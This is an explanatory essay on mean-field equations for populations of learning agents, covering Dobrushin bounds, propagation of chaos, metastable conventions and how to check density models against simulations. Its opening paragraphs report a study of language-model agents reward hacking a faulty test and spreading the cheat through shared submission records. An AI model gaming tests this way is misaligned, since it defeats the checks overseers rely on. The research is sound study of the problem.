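Agents built on language models often read each other's work, and what they read can change their behaviour even if their weights and rewards stay the same. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with a faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's submissions, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work.

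A model in which agents affect each other only through rewards would miss the effect of reading each other's work. An agent's chance of cheating depends on how many accepted cheats it has just seen. For the language model gpt-4.1, that chance was 9% with no cheats in view, 86% with one and 94% with three. Suppose that each agent in a large population sees the latest work of three random others, that the tests accept every cheat, and that the chance of cheating after seeing two cheats is 90%. If c is the current share of cheaters, an agent sees m cheats with probability C(3, m) cᵐ(1 − c)³⁻ᵐ. The average of the chances of cheating, weighted by these probabilities, gives the next share. Starting from 9%, the share rises to 28%, 58% and 84% over three rounds.

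This calculation assumes that the agents are well mixed and identical, but Vaid's results give reason to doubt both assumptions. In networks of 256 agents, each of whom saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Cheating reached 34% of agents in randomly linked networks and 26% in clustered ones, where linked agents tend to have neighbours in common, although the experiment had little power to detect such a difference. The models also behaved differently, so a mixed population needs one equation per model. Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

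Agents also cheated for reasons other than seeing a cheat. Only six agents, less than 3% of the network, could see the first planted cheat, yet 11% cheated in the next round. In a separate experiment, seeing six honest teammates fail raised cheating from 0% to 14%, so a model may also have to track the failures that agents see.

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, derived a full mean-field equation for such agents. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words and score points if the words match. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, which allows 1,365 different memories. Flint and colleagues read the probability of each word directly from the language model for every possible memory, so they measured the behaviour that other models derive from a learning rule. If xₖ is the share of agents with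 memory k, then

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j),

where Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i has memory k after meeting one with memory j. Because memories are separate boxes and not points on a line, this is a set of 1,365 ordinary equations instead of a partial differential equation.

An agent doesn't need to know its partner's memory, because that memory matters only through the word it produces. The double sum therefore reduces to the share of the population choosing each word, as in a population game. With two words, an agent could infer its partner's word from its own word and its score. These agents are close to independent learners whose critical parameters are their memories.

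The equation predicts one outcome from a given start. Large simulated populations followed it, and those that settled on a word always settled on the same one. The population size needed for this ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the language model and the pair of words. In smaller populations, chance early on could lead to the other word.

Free-form messages are harder to model because no score captures their content. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) had groups of 32 language-model agents debate mathematics questions and political statements for eight rounds. They fitted a model from the physics of magnets to about 10,000 such groups. The model reduces each message to the side it takes, and an agent's chance of holding an opinion depends on its own leaning and its neighbours' current opinions. Given only the initial opinions, the model predicted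 how individual agents' opinions would change, including on types of network it had not been fitted to.

This gives one equation per agent, which is manageable for 32 agents. If every agent listened equally to all the others and had the same leaning, the log-odds of an opinion would be linear in its share of the population. This is also the condition for a softmax equilibrium in a game where an action's payoff rises with its popularity. El and colleagues found that an even split was unstable in their groups, and that the agents, most of whom started with weak opinions, grew more committed as they talked.

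## Checking the equation against a finite population

A density equation describes infinitely many agents, while a simulation or a real town has finitely many. Theorems bound part of the difference between the two, and researchers have to measure the rest with simulations.

### Three agents can solve the equation exactly

Suppose first that there is no randomness, so every agent moves by its expected update, and that the rewards depend on the average of all N agents' probabilities. The continuity equation is then exact for any N.

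Three agents form a density of three spikes, and a spike has no slope to put into the equation. Mathematicians therefore use a weak form of the equation, which doesn't need the density's slope. It requires that, for every smooth test function θ, the population's average of θ changes at a rate equal to the average of v × dθ/dx. With N agents, the chain rule gives the rate of change of each θ(xᵢ) as v(xᵢ) × dθ/dx, evaluated at xᵢ. Averaging these rates over the agents shows that the requirement always holds.

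The lecture notes *On the Dynamics of Large Particle Systems in the Mean Field Limit* (2013) prove, for particles with smooth interactions, that the N particles and the smooth density are two solutions of the same equation with different starting points. If the agents learn without randomness, the whole error therefore comes from the starting sample and how learning changes it.

Hu and colleagues warned in 2022 that their model may be inaccurate if the density of Q-values is not smooth. Spikes and jumps in the density are a problem for a program that stores it on a grid, but the equation still holds in its weak form.

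### How far a starting error can grow

Comparing two populations requires a distance between their distributions. The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average distance agents would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. For example, if raising every commuter's probability of taking the old road by 0.01 would make one town's distribution match another's, the distance between them is 0.01.

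The mathematician Roland Dobrushin found a bound on how fast this distance can grow. Pair each agent in one population with an agent in the other, and let D be the average gap within pairs. Two paired agents drift apart for two reasons: their own parameters differ, and the populations around them differ. Suppose that a difference of one unit in either changes the drift by at most L. Then the gap between the two agents grows at most at the rate L × (their own gap) + L × D. Averaging over all pairs gives a growth rate of at most 2L × D, so

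D(t) ≤ e^(2Lt) × D(0).

D(0) is the Wasserstein distance if the initial pairing is the best possible. The lecture notes assume that any two particles push each other equally hard in opposite directions, which learners do not. But the notes use this assumption only to remove a particle's effect on itself, which is unnecessary in a population game because the population state includes every agent. *Mean field, hydrodynamic and graph limits for deterministic interacting particle systems* (2022) derives Dobrushin's estimate from a more general theorem, in which each particle can also carry a fixed label. An agent's learning rate could be such a label. *A Formalization of the Mean-Field Derivation of the Vlasov Equation* (2026) contains a computer-checked proof of the bound for particles that obey Newton's laws.

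The bound is usually far larger than the actual error. In the earlier example of Cross learners choosing between actions A and B, the drift is π(1 − π)(1.25o − 0.25). It changes by at most 1 per unit of π and by at most 0.31 per unit of o, so the distance can grow by a factor of at most e^(1.31t). If all agents start at 0.25, half of them choose A at time 6.6, when the bound on this factor is 5,800. If every agent starts at 0.251 instead, the share at that time is 0.008 higher, so the error has grown only 8-fold. The error keeps growing until about 70% choose A, when the factor is about 11. It then shrinks, because both populations end up at A, while the bound keeps growing.

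For some games there is no bound. *Mean-Field Limits in Statistical Dynamics* (2022) notes that Dobrushin's method seems limited to interactions without jumps or infinitely steep slopes. In the El Farol bar problem, going out earns 1 at 59.9% attendance and −1 at 60%, so two populations of 1,000 that differ in one agent's choice can get opposite rewards. Because the reward jumps at 60%, it has no finite Lipschitz constant L.

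### How close a sample comes to its density

The starting distance D(0) depends on how well N randomly drawn agents represent the density. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, showed that this depends on the number of parameters per agent. Their result requires extreme values to be rare, and Q-values meet this condition because they always stay within the range spanned by the rewards and the starting values.

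| Parameters per agent | Typical distance shrinks like | Agents needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | N^(−1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 2 | N^(−1/2) × log N | about 6 times as many (from N = 1,000) |
| 3 | N^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
| 10 | N^(−1/10) | 1,024 times as many |

A finite population does converge slowly to the density in many dimensions. Suppose 1,000 agents with ten Q-values each are placed uniformly at random in a ten-dimensional cube. Cutting every side in half gives 1,024 boxes, and typically more than a third of them contain no agent. The mass that the density assigns to an empty box has to come from agents in other boxes, so the distance between the population and the density can't be small.

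The table is less discouraging than it looks, because rewards depend on the population state and not on the whole distribution. The population state is an average of one fixed function, the policy, so its error shrinks like N^(−1/2) in any number of dimensions. A population with ten Q-values per agent can therefore have an accurate share on each action even if its histogram looks nothing like the density. Fournier and Guillin also show that a density made of two spikes has the N^(−1/2) rate in every dimension, as in the town of Adas and Bens, where only the number of each can be wrong.

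The theorem does not specify the constants in these rates, so finding the size of the error takes a calculation or a simulation. If Cross learners' probabilities follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, a sample of 1,000 typically lies about 0.004 from the curve, and a sample of 30 about 0.023.

### Propagation of chaos

Chance affects how real agents learn, so the N agents no longer solve the equation exactly. The theorems for this case are called propagation of chaos, where "chaos" means statistical independence. Chaos propagates to time t if, for agents that start out independent, any two agents' parameters at time t become independent as N grows and each agent's parameters follow the density p in the limit.

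For commuters, this is plausible. Ada's and Ben's estimates are related because they drive in the same traffic, but in a town of 100,000 that traffic is almost perfectly predictable, so we learn nothing about Ben's luck from Ada's. In a town of 22, Ada's choice of the old road lengthens Ben's drive, so their estimates become dependent.

Chaintron and Diez (2022), in *Propagation of chaos*, trace the idea to Ludwig Boltzmann, who assumed that two randomly chosen gas particles are independent. Mark Kac defined the property mathematically in the 1950s, and Henry McKean later proved it for particles with Gaussian noise. *Markov Transitions and the Propagation of Chaos* explains that McKean's theorem also covers the case without noise. Alain-Sol Sznitman, whose lectures are the classic reference, showed that the distribution of all N agents converges to the solution of the limiting equation. *On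 Kac's Chaos And Related Problems* (2012) shows that the two formulations are equivalent, so a few chosen agents become independent exactly when the histogram of the whole population converges to a fixed curve.

Weak correlations between agents' choices can still matter, because a population has many pairs of agents. If the correlation between every two agents' choices is 1/N, the variance of the population share is about twice what it would be under independence. These correlations grow near a tipping point, where a chance rise in one action's share makes that action more attractive to everyone. Near a tipping point, the population must therefore be much larger for the equation to describe a single run well.

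### What theorems cover for learning agents

Results for learning agents are less complete. In 2020, Hu and colleagues assumed an infinite number of agents and defined the density as the limit of the agents' distribution. They showed that this limit persists if all agents with the same parameters have the same chances of moving, but they gave no error for finite N. In 2026, Wang and colleagues stated their equation as a theorem, but for agents that move by their mean drift, and the theorem includes no estimate of the fluctuations this omits.

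Several recent papers prove convergence for related problems. *Learning Large-Scale Competitive Team Behaviors with Mean-Field Interactions* (2025) shows that the distribution of agents in a large team differs from its mean-field prediction by an amount of order 1/√N. *Mean Field Reinforcement Learning* gives a conditional version of propagation of chaos for agents that share random events, but those agents have a common objective, whereas independent learners each pursue their own reward. *A Variational Inequality Approach to Independent Learning in Static Mean-Field Games* (2025) comes closest to the commuters' situation, because its many agents repeat a game and see only noisy results of their own actions. It studies algorithms that learn to play such games well, not how a distribution of Q-values changes over time.

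There still seems to be no theorem that bounds the error for ordinary Q-learners in terms of N, α and the number of opponents m. Such a theorem would have to handle two limits. As N goes to infinity with α fixed, the population state becomes deterministic, but each agent still jumps at random, so the limit is an equation with jumps. The continuity equation follows only if α also goes to zero. For smooth rewards and a fixed number of learning times, each of length 1/α, the standard arguments suggest an error in the population state of about N^(−1/2) plus a term proportional to α. The results needed for a proof probably exist, but until someone combines them, this estimate needs to be tested.

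### How many agents are enough

If each of N agents independently takes the old road with probability 0.5, half of them take it on average, and the share that takes it on a given morning has a standard deviation of √(0.25/N).

| Agents | Standard deviation of the share | Effect on the old road's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.091 | 2.7 minutes |
| 100 | 0.050 | 1.5 minutes |
| 300 | 0.029 | 52 seconds |
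| 1,000 | 0.016 | 28 seconds |
| 100,000 | 0.0016 | 3 seconds |

Hu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that their model works well for hundreds of agents or more but may be inaccurate for dozens. The table is consistent with this, but all their experiments used 1,000 agents, so the threshold is their judgement rather than a measurement.

The threshold also depends on α. A Q-learner averages the noise over many drives, which multiplies the noise's standard deviation by √(α/(2 − α)). With 30 commuters, the standard deviation falls from 2.7 minutes to about 0.6 minutes in a driver's estimate at α = 0.1, and to 0.2 minutes at α = 0.01. A few dozen commuters who learn slowly can therefore follow the equation more closely than a few hundred who learn quickly.

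A second error remains even when learning is slow. A driver who takes the old road adds to its traffic, so the drive they experience is longer than the average one. With 30 commuters choosing at random, that driver's expected time is 35.5 minutes instead of 35. Averaging over more mornings or more runs does not reduce this difference, but it shrinks like 1/N with the number of commuters N, to about a second for 1,000 commuters.

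### Small populations that change their minds

Theorems of this kind normally cover only a short, fixed period. In the Cross learners' example, if the starting sample is at a distance of 1/√N from the density, Dobrushin's bound exceeds 1, the largest distance possible, at time 2.6 for 1,000 agents and at time 5.3 for a million. Squaring the number of agents only doubles the time. *Metastable confinement of particle systems near linearly stable McKean-Vlasov equilibria* (2026) describes this as typical, with estimates that are informative only up to times of order log N.

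The equation usually stays accurate for much longer than that, but in some games it eventually fails however many agents there are. Take the product-choice game after its rules have changed, when a Mac is worth 0.5 + o and a Windows computer 1.5 − o. At τ = 3 there are two stable resting points, with 93% and 7% of agents on Macs. The density equation keeps a population at whichever one it reaches. To see what a finite population does, let one agent at a time look at the current rewards and choose by softmax. Sooner or later, enough agents happen to pick the unpopular product at once for the rest to follow. The average waiting time is easy to calculate for such a simple process:

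| Agents | Choices per agent before the population switches |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 360 |
| 100 | about a million |
| 300 | about 10¹⁶ |

A population of 30 agents switches conventions regularly, while a population of 300 practically never does, because the waiting time between switches grows exponentially with N. For Q-learners, which average over about 1/α rounds, the exponent should grow like N/α, so slow learners would switch even more rarely.

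The answer therefore depends on the order of the limits. If N goes to infinity first and then time, the population stays at 93% Macs forever. If time goes to infinity first, every finite population spends half of its time in each convention, so its long-run average is 50%. A larger N changes only how long it takes to approach that average.

This game has the same structure as the Curie–Weiss model of a magnet. *On uniform in time propagation of chaos in metastable cases* (2025) studies that model and notes that the finite system can match its limiting equation for all time only if the equation has a single steady state. If there are several, the time it takes to move between them grows exponentially with the number of particles. *Long-time propagation of chaos and exit times for metastable mean-field particle systems* (2025) proves for a class of diffusing particles that the approximation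 holds up to exponentially long times. It also proves that the escape time approximately follows an exponential distribution, so knowing how long the population has stayed does not help predict when it will leave. *Metastability and Sharp Propagation-of-Chaos Thresholds for Mean-Field Interacting Diffusions on the Circle* (2026) finds the time, on an exponential scale, beyond which the approximation fails. For games, Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull had already bounded in 2003 how long a finite population stays near a stable state of its deterministic equation.

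These problems don't arise when there is one attracting resting point. *Quantitative propagation of chaos for particle systems with memory* (2026) gives conditions under which the limits of large N and long time can be exchanged. The error is then at most the sum of a term that depends on N and a term that decreases over time. The commuting town with Q-learners should behave this way because it has a single resting point, which the population returns to after every deviation.

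Populations with a continuous range of resting points are an intermediate case. Cross learners who commute can rest with any spread of policies that averages 0.5, and nothing pulls them back to a particular one. Random fluctuations can therefore move the population far along this range in a time that grows only in proportion to N. The same should happen to populations that cycle forever in games like rock-paper-scissors.

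### Cross learners that lock into the worse action

The equation can also fail in the long run for a reason unrelated to the number of agents. Suppose a Cross learner chooses between an action that always earns 0.55 and one that always earns 0.45. The drift moves its probability of taking the better action towards 1 from any starting point between 0 and 1. But the actual learner moves in jumps, and because both rewards are positive, taking the worse action makes that action more likely too. After an unlucky run, the learner hardly ever tries the better action again. Every Cross learner eventually settles on one action, and some settle on the worse one.

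I estimated how often the learner locks into the worse action using a diffusion approximation corrected for the size of the jumps. If the learner starts with a probability of 0.5 for the better action, this happens about 2% of the time at α = 0.1 and 12% at α = 0.2. If it starts with a probability of 0.1, this happens almost 50% of the time at α = 0.1, about 20% at α = 0.05, and less than 0.1% at α = 0.01.

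If a population's rewards stay at these values, these are also the shares of agents who end up wrong, and adding agents does not reduce them. The continuity equation predicts a share of zero, and only a smaller α brings the population closer to that prediction. Borgers and Sarin's theorem linking Cross learning to the replicator equation covers any fixed stretch of time as the steps shrink. This example shows why it can't be extended to infinite time with steps of a fixed size.

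### The tests of 2019 and 2020

In 2019, Hu and colleagues tested their equation for Q-learners on four two-player games: the prisoner's dilemma, choosing a side of the road, the stag hunt and hawk–dove. They used α = 0.1 and τ = 2, and averaged 100 runs of 1,000 agents for each setting. In each round, agents played either 50 random opponents or all 999 others. The starting Q-values had narrow, bell-shaped distributions, slightly higher for the first action than for the second. For the stag hunt, they also tried three other starting distributions. The predicted averages of the Q-values and policies generally coincided with the simulated ones, and the number of opponents made no visible difference.

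This shows that the equation gets the speed and path of learning right in these games. It is weaker evidence about outcomes. In three of the four games, the softmax condition for a resting point has only one solution (90% defection in the prisoner's dilemma, 98% stag in the stag hunt and 50% hawks in hawk–dove), so any model with the right resting points would end up in the right place in those games. Hu and colleagues chose the stag hunt for its sensitivity to the starting point, but at τ = 2 the starting point can affect only the path to the resting point.

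Choosing a side is the exception, with stable resting points at 98% and 2% on the left. The agents started with about 60% on the left, well above the tipping point at 50%. Starting at exactly 50% would have been a harder test, because the equation then predicts an even split forever, while each simulated population would tip to one side within a few hundred rounds. The average over 100 runs would still be close to 50% and would seem to confirm the prediction, even though no single run would stay there.

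The 2020 tests covered Cross learners, Q-learners and gradient learners in five settings: a public goods game, the Mac and Windows game from two starting points, and the El Farol game with a fixed and with a changing threshold. They again used 100 runs of 1,000 agents. Gradient learners and Q-learners had a learning rate of 0.05. Cross learners had a step size of 0.01, small enough that they were very unlikely to lock into the worse action. Hu and colleagues compared only one number per round, the population's average probability of taking the first action. The predicted curves followed the simulated ones for all three learners, even when the El Farol threshold changed twice.

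The Q-learners' defection rate of around 0.7 in the public goods game is slightly below the softmax resting point of 0.73. Rounding may explain the difference, but the rate also depends on when one reads the curve. If all agents start with both Q-values at 0.5, the average starting value in the experiment, the drift equations give a defection rate of 0.69 after 100 rounds, 0.71 after 150 and 0.72 after 200. The rate rises slowly at the end because agents seldom cooperate and so are slow to learn how little cooperation earns. A curve that looks flat at 0.7 is therefore consistent with a resting point at 0.73.

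### What the reviewers objected to

The reviewers of the 2019 paper by Hu and colleagues disagreed about its experiments. One called the validation insufficient and the contribution incremental, while another found the experiments very convincing. A third noted that the games were small, and asked whether the equation for individual Q-values holds only as the learning rate goes to zero and whether the discarded terms of the Taylor series matter. NeurIPS (2019) accepted the paper for its theory despite the split scores.

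Truncating the Taylor series is not a concern, because the discarded terms are zero in these games. The question about the learning rate was a good one, but the experiments did not answer it, because all of the 2019 tests used the same α. All of the tests in both papers also used the same N, and every game had two actions. The two values of m were both so large that their effects on the noise are almost indistinguishable. The criticism of the validation was therefore fair, though it concerns how much the tests could reveal, not whether the equation passed them.

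The main weakness of this check is that it compares averages. When agents start alike and chance spreads them out, the average Q-value can stay almost right while the predicted distribution, a single spike, is wrong. Russell and colleagues use a better method in their work on choosing partners, where they compare the prediction with histograms.

The comparisons were also visual. With 100 runs of 1,000 agents, the average share has a standard error of at most about 0.002, so these simulations could have detected an error of half a percentage point, but lines that close look identical on a printed graph. The 2022 paper added a band for the standard deviation across runs, which shows whether the runs agree with one another. Its time-varying product-choice game is also the most demanding of these tests, because the population could have settled on either product and the equation had to predict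 the right one.

### A checking procedure

The first step is to find every resting point of the model, which for Q-learners means every solution of the softmax condition. If there are several, the check should include starting distributions close to the tipping point. Testing the solver on a case with a known answer, such as the Cross learners' example, helps distinguish its errors from errors in the equation.

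Next, to separate the effect of the starting sample from that of chance during learning, we can draw N agents and use them twice, once in a simulation of the real learning rule and once as particles that follow the drift. The difference between the particles and the density equation comes from the sample and the solver. The difference between the particles and the simulated agents comes from chance during learning or from a wrong drift.

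The next step is to compare whole distributions at several times. When each agent has one parameter, the Wasserstein distance is easy to compute by sorting the simulated values, pairing them in order with the same number of evenly spaced quantiles of the predicted density, and averaging the absolute differences. For Q-learners with two actions, this can be done for each Q-value and for the gap between them, which determines the policy. The distance between two independent simulations gives a baseline for judging whether a distance is large. If the equation is no further from a simulation than another simulation is, a better equation would not be noticeable at that N.

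After that, change one setting at a time:

| Change | What to expect if the equation is sound |
|---|---|
| Four times as many agents | Differences between runs halve |
| α ten times smaller, ten times as many rounds | The error in the average falls about tenfold, and the spread of agents that start alike falls about threefold |
| Four times as many opponents | The spread of Q-values at rest halves |

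The rows help locate a fault. If the runs stop becoming more alike as N grows, they may contain a shock that hits everyone, or different runs may be settling at different resting points. If the error in the average does not shrink as α does, the drift is probably wrong, as it is when someone uses the replicator equation for ordinary Q-learners. The effect of m is clearest between 1 and 20 opponents, so testing only 50 and 999 reveals little about it. People often make the mistake of changing N and α together, which leaves it unclear which one caused an improvement.

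Plots should show individual runs alongside their average. If some populations end at one convention and some at another, the results should include how many reached each one and a comparison of each group with the solution that starts on its side of the tipping point.

A simulation should continue after the curves first look flat. A Q-learner's estimate for its rarest action is the slowest to adjust, taking about 1/(απ) rounds to close most of its error, where π is that action's probability. At α = 0.05 and a probability of 8%, that is 250 rounds, and the simulation should run for several times as long. A shorter run can miss a late recovery like that of the Macs in the product-choice game.
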